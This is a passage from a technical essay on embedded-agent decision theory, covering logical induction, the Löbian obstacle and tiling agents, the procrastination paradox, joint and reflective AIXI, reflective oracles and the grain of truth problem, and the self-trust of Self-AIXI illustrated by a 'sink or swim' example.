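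Newcomb's problem shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the agent normally takes one box and the predictor can't foresee its random choices. When the agent happens to take both boxes, it gets \$1,001,000, so it learns to take both. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets \$1,000. If it now tries one box at random, it gets nothing. Its experience therefore keeps favouring two boxes, even though it earns \$999,000 less per round than when it normally took one.

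This wouldn't happen if the predictor's copy of the agent made the same random choices. But cousin_it points out that arranging this amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, and that with separate sources of randomness the agent behaves much like a CDT agent.

### Probabilities for unproved sentences

An ordinary Bayesian agent can't be unsure what its own program will output, because probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. To treat its output as an open question, the agent needs probabilities for sentences that it has neither proved nor refuted. A computer can't assign these probabilities consistently with all the consequences of a rich theory such as arithmetic. If the agent starts from a rough guess and updates on each new theorem, its beliefs can swing back and forth for ever.

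Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 as a way round this. It works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on mathematical sentences, and the price of each bet serves as the probability of its sentence. The prices can contain errors, provided that no quickly computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Demski and Garrabrant call it an early attempt at a counterpart of Solomonoff induction that covers uncertainty about mathematics.

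*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that spurious counterfactuals also arise for agents that use logical inductors. Suppose a trader bets that the agent would get nothing if it took the \$10. The bet lowers the market's estimate for that action, and the agent takes the \$5, so the bet never settles. The trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round. An agent that has become nearly certain of its next action, perhaps by reading its own code, is especially vulnerable because its estimate for the other action is then a ratio of two tiny prices.

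The post describes epsilon-exploration, a possible remedy, as the counterpart of playing chicken. Earlier and simpler versions of the agent will have taken the \$10 at random, and the trader will have lost those bets. But the agent then has the security guard's problem. Logical induction therefore supplies the missing probabilities but doesn't settle how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

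### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust other agents that reason the same way, including its future self. AIXI takes its future choices for granted, but an agent that can rewrite its own code has to check them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky announced work with Marcello Herreshoff on "tiling" agents, which approve building successors very similar to themselves, like identical tiles repeated across a floor.

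Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a cautious agent of this kind that has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component proposes other actions, each with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and acts on the proposal only if the proof is valid.

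Now the component proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. Nobody can list in advance what the successor will do, but it will always use either its own fallback or an action that it has proved to be at least as good. To approve the replacement, the agent therefore needs to know that what the successor proves is true:

$$\Box P\rightarrow P\quad\text{for every relevant sentence } P.$$

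If the successor uses the same proof system as the agent, Löb's theorem allows the agent to prove "if $\phi$ is provable, then $\phi$" only for sentences $\phi$ that it can already prove. An agent required to prove this for every sentence would need an inconsistent system. It would have to prove "if $0=1$ is provable, then $0=1$", which amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Requiring it only for claims about the successor's actions also fails, because the agent would then be able to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

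The Löbian obstacle is that an agent relying on ordinary mathematics can't approve a successor that relies on the same mathematics, even if the change is obviously safe. The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. For such a machine, doing nothing counts as rewriting itself into an identical machine, which it can't prove to be consistent. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so it might happen to choose the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

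The agent could instead use a stronger system than its successor. For example, the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can be extended seven times, each time by adding an axiom that the previous system's theorems are true. An agent that uses the seventh extension can trust a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites the agent is left with ZFC and the sequence has no weaker system for its successor.

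Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a chain that never runs out. Theory number $n$ is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

$$\text{if } n \text{ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory } n+1 \text{ is consistent.}$$

For any particular $n$, this condition can be checked mechanically, and it always holds if ZFC is consistent. Each theory can therefore prove that the next one is consistent. This is weaker than proving that all the next theory's theorems are true, but it is enough for goals such as "never destroy the world". Suppose the successor proved that it would never destroy the world, but later destroyed it. If the world is computable, a finite calculation would show the destruction at some particular time, and the successor's theory would prove that too. The theory would then be inconsistent,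 which the first agent has ruled out.

Stuart Armstrong observed that agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the Löbian obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on his remark and sketch results for two versions of UDT. The later version chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on what the agent does, and not on whether it rewrote itself, this agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour from the start. They admit that the result is unsatisfying, because an agent that makes a single choice at the start has no later self to trust.

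The earlier version of UDT chooses each response separately, so its choices may not coordinate. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that it presses green on the other occasion, it presses red. It might then want to rewrite itself as an agent that coordinates better. To prove that it won't, Demski and colleagues at first assume that such failures don't occur, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable.

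### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust causes the opposite failure, known as the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button to be pressed eventually and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

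Every step of the reasoning leaves the task to a later step, and none carries it out. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory can't argue this way, because it can't prove that its later self's theorems are true. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects set theory from the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

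Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about endless chains of theories in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. If these theories extend Peano arithmetic, they have only nonstandard models, meaning they are true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Such a theory can imply that the button gets pressed at some numbered step, even though that step comes after every step the agent will ever reach.

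Fallenstein's chain avoids this because each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all the theories in the chain are true of the ordinary natural numbers, so none of them can prove that the button gets pressed if nobody ever presses it. Replacing proof with probability doesn't by itself avoid the paradox. Fallenstein found that a probabilistic system Christiano and colleagues designed to get round the Löbian obstacle falls into it in almost the same form.

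A deadline removes the procrastination paradox. If the button stops working after step 100, the agent at step 100 can't leave the job to a later agent, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to wait. A reader of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the problem hard to take seriously, since many ways of reasoning break down in infinite situations and such situations seem very unlikely. But designers can't set a deadline for an agent that is supposed to look after something indefinitely.

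## AIXI variants that predict their own actions

An agent that reasons about its own program by searching for proofs can end up taking the smaller of two bills. A more direct way to include AIXI in its own world model uses no proofs and changes only what its programs predict. In Hutter's definition, each program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The variant has each program print the actions too, so the same program must account for both what the agent does and what it sees. Wyeth had this idea when he first started working with Hutter and was convinced he had solved the problem. He now thinks it makes a worse theory of intelligence.

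### One prior for the whole history

Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. People had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before them. Write $h$ for the history before cycle $t$, $\nu_i$ for the distribution over whole histories that program $i$ defines, and $w_i$ for that program's initial weight. The universal prior $\xi_U$ now covers actions and percepts together. When joint AIXI considers action $a_t$, it gives percept $e_t$ the probability

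$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t),\qquad w_i(h\,a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

It then plans as AIXI does, with alternating maxima and averages, but it weights programs differently. The term $\nu_i(h\,a_t)$ is the probability that program $i$ gave to the history so far, including the agent's past actions, together with the action the agent is considering. In ordinary AIXI, a program's weight depends only on how well it predicted the percepts.

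Suppose that programs P and Q start with equal weight and have predicted every percept equally well. P gives the agent a 90% chance of outputting 1 in each cycle, and Q gives it 50%. After ten outputs of 1, ordinary AIXI still gives them equal weight, but joint AIXI favours P by a factor of $1.8^{10}$, or about 357. If P also implies that the power will fail tomorrow, joint AIXI now expects a power cut solely because of its own behaviour. This inference can be sensible, for example if the factory that builds machines with a habit of outputting 1 also has bad wiring.

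Joint AIXI also treats the action it is considering as evidence. The odds for P rise to about 643 to 1 when it considers an eleventh 1, and fall to about 71 to 1 when it considers a 0. Joint AIXI therefore chooses much like the action-evidential agent of Everitt and colleagues.

### The repeater

Solomonoff's guarantee covers data generated by some distribution in the mixture. Ordinary AIXI predicts only percepts, but joint AIXI also predicts its own actions. As Wyeth points out, the agent choosing those actions is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the guarantee does not cover them.

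This might not matter in practice. When joint AIXI plans, it chooses the actions itself and only has to predict the percepts, which may follow from the actions by a very simple rule. In the simplest case, the repeater environment returns each action as a reward of 0 or 1, and a person would notice the pattern within a few cycles.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint prior can fail to learn that each reward copies the action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the next reward copying the action falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely many times. They adapt this result from a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on whether the universal prior can predict some bits of a sequence when the other bits may be arbitrarily unpredictable.

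If that level were 0.9, then after a hundred drops the prior would assign the observed rewards a combined probability below $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. This probability tends to zero as the drops continue, which can't happen in ordinary AIXI because the copying program keeps its weight.

The fault lies in missing probability. Solomonoff's normalisation corrects it by dividing each prediction by the total that the prior gives to all possible next symbols:

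$$\hat\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x'\mid x_{<t})}.$$

For example, the joint prior might give the right reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.0001, which leaves 0.3999 unassigned. Normalisation raises the right reward's probability to about 0.9998. Wyeth and Hutter show that, after normalisation, the probability of the right percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as percepts keep coming. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

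Together, the two theorems imply that the uncorrected prior repeatedly gives weight to the possibility that no reward will come from the repeater at all, but doesn't come to favour the wrong reward. If missing probability means death, as Martin and colleagues propose, joint AIXI could observe a perfectly regular world for ever and still keep giving weight to the possibility that it will die after the next cycle.

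The failure theorem shows only that a bad sequence of actions exists. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, because they found no useful guarantee about the agent's own choices. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments, so the common assumption that it fails is unproven.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that keeps the joint programs but reweights them only by how well they predicted the percepts. This mixture can't lose track of the repeater, because its probabilities never fall below a fixed fraction of AIXI's. In their view, it gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but updates those weights by causal standards.

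### What joint prediction does to Model 2

Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss Christiano's machine, so any consequences for it must be inferred from their definitions. Model 2, the program that only runs physics, previously ignored the outputs it received. In the joint setting it receives no outputs and instead prints what the circuits put on the output wire, followed by what the camera sees. It gets credit for predicting both.

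Joint prediction removes one defence against Christiano's argument. Model 1, in which the outputs control the wire, could overtake a rough version of Model 2 because it was given the outputs instead of having to predict them. Under the joint prior, every program has to predict the outputs, so Model 1 loses that advantage.

But Model 2 no longer implies that outputs do nothing. Suppose a rough version of it assigns 95% probability to the machine outputting 1 and lighting the lamp. Joint AIXI evaluates an output of 0 using what this program predicts after a 0 on the wire, which is a dark lamp. The two outputs now have different values under the program with most of the weight, so silly exceptions no longer determine the choice. Christiano's own remedy, a machine that calculates the utility it would expect on learning its output, works in much the same way.

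The problem returns if Model 2 is certain of its prediction. An exact simulation that predicts an output of 1 gives 0 no probability, so joint AIXI rules it out when considering an output of 0. The remaining programs are those that gave 0 some probability, such as a simulation of physics in which a transistor misfires. If those programs also predict that a machine with a misfiring transistor soon breaks down, joint AIXI will expect disaster from a harmless output. Demski and Garrabrant's agent avoided the right-hand path for the same reason. Joint prediction therefore seems to replace existential despair with a milder fault, which affects only outputs that the machine is nearly sure it won't produce.

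The repeater theorems are also relevant to Christiano's worry, because the repeater is the simplest world in which outputs make a difference. Ordinary AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict the repeater, but joint AIXI is guaranteed to do so only after normalisation.

### The grain of truth problem

Joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives zero probability to the process that really generates the history. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the grain-of-truth condition in 1993 for repeated games. If each player plays the best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs give some probability to what the other player really does, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

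The condition is hard to satisfy for all players at once. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a small set of strategies that satisfies it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then always defects. One strategy in the set never defects first. A player who believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies does best to cooperate until a defection seems close and then defect first. This response is also in the set, so both players are right to believe that the other uses a strategy from the set. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

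*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't help. Suppose player 1 uses a strategy that player 2 has never considered, and player 2 starts considering it. This changes player 2's beliefs, so player 2's best strategy may become one that player 1 has never considered. If player 1 adds that one, player 1's best strategy may change in turn. The process can stop only at a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

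AIXI has this problem even when there are no other agents, since no program in its hypothesis class can compute its policy. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, which rules out an environment that contains the agent. More than twenty years passed before anyone found a large hypothesis class that avoids this problem.

### An oracle that has to flip a coin

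Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano himself supplied the missing tool in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and roughly asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. Leike and colleagues require the answers to obey two rules:

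$$\begin{aligned}\Pr[T(x)=1]>p\;&\Rightarrow\;\text{the oracle answers yes},\\ \Pr[T(x)=0]>1-p\;&\Rightarrow\;\text{the oracle answers no}.\end{aligned}$$

When neither condition holds, the oracle can give either answer or choose at random.

The oracle avoids contradictions because it can answer at random. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that could not answer at random would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

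Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability $1-q$ and 0 with probability $q$.

- If $q$ is less than one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The first rule then requires the oracle always to answer yes, so $q$ would have to be 1.
- If $q$ is greater than one half, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The second rule then requires the oracle always to answer no, so $q$ would have to be 0.
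- If $q$ is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither rule applies, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

So every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. If the contrary program's query uses a threshold of 90% instead of 50%, the oracle must, by the same reasoning, answer yes 10% of the time, and the program outputs 1 exactly 90% of the time.

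Programs that may never finish give the oracle more freedom. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes for every threshold below 0.3 and no for every threshold above 0.5, but it can switch from yes to no anywhere in between. If it switches at 0.4, another program can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, then use 0.4 as the probability of a 1 and 0.6 as the probability of a 0. The oracle has in effect divided the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, turning the semimeasure into a probability measure. Much like normalisation, this leaves no missing probability for the agent to interpret as death.

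### Reflective AIXI

In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the oracle to build a reflective version of AIXI. Its definition differs from AIXI's only in letting the programs that generate environments consult the oracle. The hypothesis class contains every environment that such a program can generate, once the oracle has distributed any missing probability. As in AIXI, actions are inputs, and simpler programs can have more weight.

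Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs and its best policy are both on the same level as these programs. The weighted average of all the environments in the class, after completion by the oracle, is itself an environment in the class. For the policy, suppose the agent has two actions, with values $V_1$ and $V_2$ between 0 and 1. They construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

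$$\tfrac12\,(V_1-V_2+1)$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds one half. With values of 0.9 and 0.4 the probability is 0.75, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are exactly equal, the probability is one half and the oracle can answer either way, but then either action will do. The 2015 paper had stated this result without proving it.

A program with the oracle can therefore simulate the agent, and the agent can consider worlds that contain it. AIXI could not do this, as Leike and Hutter showed with an environment that simulates AIXI and rewards only deviations from what it would do. The reflective agent can face a similar environment, which predicts which of two actions the agent will take in each cycle and gives a reward of 1 only if the prediction is wrong. If the agent were certain to choose one action, the environment would predict it,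 and the other action would earn more reward. When the agent knows these rules, the only consistent solution gives both actions the same value and makes the agent choose each with probability one half. The agent then gets the reward half the time, because the environment can calculate the probability of each action but not which one the agent will randomly choose.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Its actions come from a program of the same kind as its hypotheses, so the two researchers see no reason to treat those actions as if an adversary chose them.

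### Agents that model one another

The oracle was originally designed for game theory, and the strongest theorems concern several agents. Leike and colleagues prove that when every agent knows the game and the other agents' policies, a consistent set of best policies exists, even though each agent's best policy is defined in terms of the others'. The result covers any game that a program with the oracle can run, and programs with the oracle can also carry out these policies. The policies form a Nash equilibrium, and each remains the best response even in situations that never arise in play.

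An agent that has to learn the game may do much worse. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its policy, but with a suitable dogmatic prior each expects to lose all future reward if it does. Both players have a grain of truth, since the class contains their opponent's policy, but they never reach an equilibrium.

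Thompson sampling, which draws at random from the agent's beliefs, avoids this. If every agent uses it, then in any computable game and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. The agents don't have to know the game, or even that other agents exist. They can still be wrong about histories they never visit.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, extend it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They acknowledge that the earlier paper didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, because it concentrated on unknown games, and they supply the proof. In a known, repeated game where players see each other's moves, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over all policies that use the oracle end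 up playing close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need Thompson sampling, and they don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed.

This is surprising in matching pennies, where the equilibrium for players who care almost only about the current round is a fair coin flip. A rational player flips a coin only if both choices have exactly the same expected value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such ties almost never occur if small random amounts perturb the rewards, so the players can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued perturbations. The oracle also determines how the programs that never finish are completed, which affects the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. The answer is mathematically sound,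 but it makes the players' good behaviour depend on fine details of the oracle.

### Finding the oracle in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can approach that oracle's answers but can't calculate how close it is.

The algorithm lists all possible queries in order. At stage $k$ it considers only the first $k$ queries and assigns each a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, using the assigned probabilities, and checks whether any of them breaks a rule. If none does, the next stage adds one query and uses multiples of $2^{-(k+1)}$, keeping the earlier probabilities close to their previous values. If no continuation passes, the algorithm goes back a stage and tries another assignment.

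At stage 3, each of three queries has nine possible probabilities, so there are at most 729 assignments to check. At stage 10 there are about $10^{30}$. The number is still finite at every stage, and an earlier proof shows that a reflective oracle exists, so some path through the stages never fails. The algorithm therefore revises its choice for any given stage only finitely often.

Such an oracle can't determine whether an arbitrary program halts. If it could, a program could use that ability to calculate the oracle's answer about that program, since the oracle is limit-computable, and then do the opposite without flipping a coin. The oracle would have to give a definite answer about this program, and the answer would be wrong. Randomising prevents this by limiting what programs can learn from the oracle just enough to rule out the contradiction.

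Reflective AIXI is limit-computable because its oracle is. The usual AIXI is not limit-computable, for two reasons that the oracle removes by settling exact ties either way and completing the programs that stop. Wyeth and Hutter point out that anyone could therefore, in principle, interrupt an algorithm for reflective AIXI at any time and get a provisional action.

They also call its remaining reliance on unlimited computing power a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Wyeth adds that an agent with this much computing power never has to think about using a calculator or a scratchpad. The theory is therefore of little use for a machine that must decide which calculations are worth its time. He considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence.

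### Many oracles

The oracle has only one possible answer for the contrary program, but several for other programs. For example, an agreeable program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. If the oracle always answers no, the program never outputs 1, so that answer is correct too. Answering by a fair coin flip also satisfies the definition, which does not favour any of the three.

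The choice of oracle matters when two agents interact. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road and will crash unless both drivers keep to their left or both keep to their right. Each driver asks an oracle what the other will do. One reflective oracle predicts that both will keep left, and another predicts that both will keep right. The drivers pass safely if they share either oracle, but they can crash if they use different ones, even though each is consistent.

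Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They find it sensible for a single agent that predicts itself and its environment, and they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. Also, not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Any probability measure, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle, because the oracle's answers about programs that never finish can encode the measure.

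It is an open question whether reflective oracles are the natural solution to the grain of truth problem or one of many. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a prediction model that can make consistent predictions about worlds whose inhabitants use the same model.

### Model 2 with a grain of truth

None of these papers applies reflective oracles to Christiano's argument, but their definitions suggest that a grain of truth alone makes existential despair more likely. Exact AIXI had some protection from despair because no program can simulate it. A program with a reflective oracle can simulate reflective AIXI by querying the oracle for the agent's next action. If the agent's world is simple and contains the oracle, Model 2 is in the agent's model class and its predictions can all be correct. Reflective AIXI still evaluates an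 action by writing it on the program's input tape, and Model 2 still ignores that tape. The silly exceptions could then outweigh Model 1, as they did in Christiano's machine.

Ties between actions offer a partial defence. Each time the oracle breaks a tie with a fair coin flip and the agent's camera shows the result, Model 2 loses one bit of its lead, as it does after a visible quantum coin flip. An agent that plays matching pennies and can see its own coin might therefore eliminate the lead, but an agent that rarely faces a tie would take far longer.

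The theorems about several agents support the same conclusion. Christiano suggested that a machine unable to see its own circuits might still infer that physics governs it after meeting other computers of the same design. Reflective AIXI can model such computers exactly, and the same model fits the computer it runs on. Because the oracle is limit computable, a real machine could use successive approximations of it. An early approximation can't yet accurately answer questions about the machine's own program, so Model 2 predicts badly and the machine can favour Model 1. That protection could disappear as the approximation improves.

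The two repairs work better together. When an agent, such as Self-reflective AIXI, both predicts its own actions and has a reflective oracle, its actions come from a process that its prior includes. The standard convergence theorems therefore apply, and it learns to predict its own history. Because the agent predicts actions along with percepts, Model 2 gives a separate prediction for each output instead of the same percepts for all of them. Wyeth shows that with the oracle it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent uses one prior for the whole history or separate priors for its policy and its environment, since both give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. That factor could still matter here, because Model 2's lead of $2^{10{,}000}$ over Model 1 is also a constant factor.

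The remaining case is an action that the agent is nearly sure it won't take. Wyeth notes that the agent never divides by zero, because its prior gives every finite history some probability. But learning can drive an action's probability very close to zero, and he regards what happens then as an open problem that nobody has yet specified properly. A machine that has read its own circuits and is almost certain that it will light the lamp would still judge the alternative by whichever improbable programs had allowed for it.

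## Agents unsure of what they will do next

AIXI, joint AIXI and reflective AIXI all plan as if they will keep picking the best action until their horizon. Another kind of agent chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones. It values the next action by what it expects to do afterwards, which may not be the best it could do.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) define an agent of this kind, called Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. They wanted a more efficient agent than AIXI, which searches through every possible future and then discards the results when the next percept arrives. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero retain some of the results of their search by training a network to predict the moves it will pick. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of this method.

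The agent keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which serves as its model of itself:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a_t\mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the current weight of policy $\pi$. After each action, the agent multiplies every policy's weight by the probability which that policy gave to the action, and rescales. It chooses by the rule

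$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The rule has one max at the front and none further along.

Self-prediction can take the place of planning. In a small example, some tasks give a reward of 10 if the agent makes two correct choices in a row and nothing otherwise, while a safe alternative gives 4. The self-model starts with 99% of its weight on a policy that flips coins and 1% on a policy that always chooses correctly. The agent values starting a task at about 5, so it starts, and then makes the second choice correctly because the correct option gives more reward. After ten tasks, the second choices alone have multiplied the odds of the correct policy by 1,024, raising its weight to about 91%. The agent will then attempt a task that needs three correct choices.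 At the outset, it would have valued that task at less than 3 and taken the safe 4.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value under its own beliefs tends to zero on the histories it produces. If Self-AIXI also learns to predict correctly what would happen under AIXI's policy, it eventually does as well as AIXI would in the true environment. They also tested small approximations of both agents in five environments, and the self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

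The theorems need two assumptions. The first is that the mixture $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which is the grain of truth condition applied to the agent itself. The paper gives no class of policies that satisfies this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently show that reflective oracles provide one. The second assumption, that the agent is "sensible off-policy", has turned out to be much harder to justify.

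### The swimmer who stays ashore

In July 2025 Wyeth described self-reflective AIXI, which combines one-step planning with a single universal prior over actions and percepts, built on a reflective oracle. Its rule is

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[\sum_i\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h\,a\Bigr],$$

where $\xi$ is now the joint prior and $\gamma_i$ is the discount on the reward in cycle $i$. The agent picks the action after which it expects the most reward, and its own later actions are among the things it has to predict.

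In the "sink or swim" example, which Wyeth credits to a contributor named Diffractor, an agent would like to move to another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once it is in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim, but an agent that is unsure whether it would swim may stay ashore.

To put numbers on this, let the agent earn 6 in total if it stays, 9 if it reaches the other island, and 0 if it drowns. AIXI values jumping at 9, because it assumes that it will pick the better option once it is wet. If the one-step planner believes that, having jumped, it would swim with probability $s$, it values jumping at $9s$. It jumps when

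$$9s>6,\quad\text{that is, when } s>\tfrac23.$$

So an agent with 60% trust in itself stays on the first island for good. The trust it needs depends on what each outcome is worth. If the other island were worth only 6.1, the agent would need more than 98% trust. If a lifeguard brought sinking agents back to shore, so that sinking was worth 5 instead of 0, 25% would be enough. The agent also has to trust itself for the whole crossing. If the swim takes a hundred separate decisions and the agent treats them as independent, it needs about 99.6% trust in each.

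The doubt is mistaken at each of these levels. Once in the water, the agent would swim even if it strongly doubted that it would keep swimming, because swimming offers some chance of 9 and sinking offers 0. But it gets no evidence of this while it stays on land. Like the greenhouse agent, it fails to act because of an untested belief, though its belief is about itself rather than the world.

The example also explains the "sensible off-policy" assumption. Let $\Delta$ be the best possible value minus the value that the self-model predicts. The assumption requires that, on average, $\Delta$ after the worst next action stays below $1/\gamma$ times what it is after the agent's own next action, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, it may be at most about 11% larger. Now consider the agent on the shore. It stays because it thinks jumping is worth no more than staying. Its estimate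 for jumping is too low only because of the shortfall it predicts in the water, which lies one cycle ahead and therefore counts $\gamma$ times. It follows that

$$\Delta_{\text{shore}}\le\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{water}},$$

so the shortfall in the water is at least $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall on the shore. Whenever misplaced self-doubt keeps the agent ashore, the assumption fails.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments, but the example with two islands and water is not exotic. Wyeth calls the assumption inscrutable and thinks it essentially assumes the conclusion. The inequality supports him, since the assumption excludes exactly the kind of behaviour that would stop Self-AIXI from matching AIXI.

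### When the doubt is justified

A designer could make the agent jump by letting it plan its later actions, as AIXI does. But some agents don't control their later actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, planning each time to behave properly.

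Wyeth makes a similar change to an older example by Nate Soares, in which a box destroys its prizes if it detects heat from an agent that is thinking too hard. He doesn't find the original convincing, because an approximation of AIXI could learn from experience that certain computations precede the loss of the prizes. In his version, the heat affects the agent's own hardware and causes decisions it didn't intend. AIXI wouldn't learn to foresee these, since it plans its decisions and never predicts them.

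The radioactive room can have the same payoffs as the water, with 9 for cleaning the room properly, 0 for misbehaving inside and 6 for staying out. Suppose radiation lets the robot behave properly only 40% of the time, and the one-step planner has 40% trust in itself in both situations.

| Agent | In the water it would always swim | In the room it behaves properly 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Jumps and gets 9 | Enters and gets 3.6 on average |
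| One-step planner | Stays ashore and gets 6 | Stays out and gets 6 |
| Hardened AIXI, once it has learned about the radiation | Jumps and gets 9 | Stays out and gets 6 |

The one-step planner holds the same belief about itself in both columns. The belief is accurate in the room but wrong in the water, and the agent can't tell whether it is accurate without going in. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is inherent.

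The last row suggests that the trade-off may be avoidable, because hardened AIXI can treat the radiation as a fact about the room while still planning its own choices. But it has to recompute its past choices perfectly, which self-reflective AIXI doesn't need to do.

The two agents also differ when someone swaps their actions. If an electrode turns every "left" into "right" and every "right" into "left", hardened AIXI learns to choose left in order to go right. Self-reflective AIXI records only the actions carried out, so it keeps choosing the action it prefers and gets the other. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should specify which action an agent prefers, assuming the agent has control.

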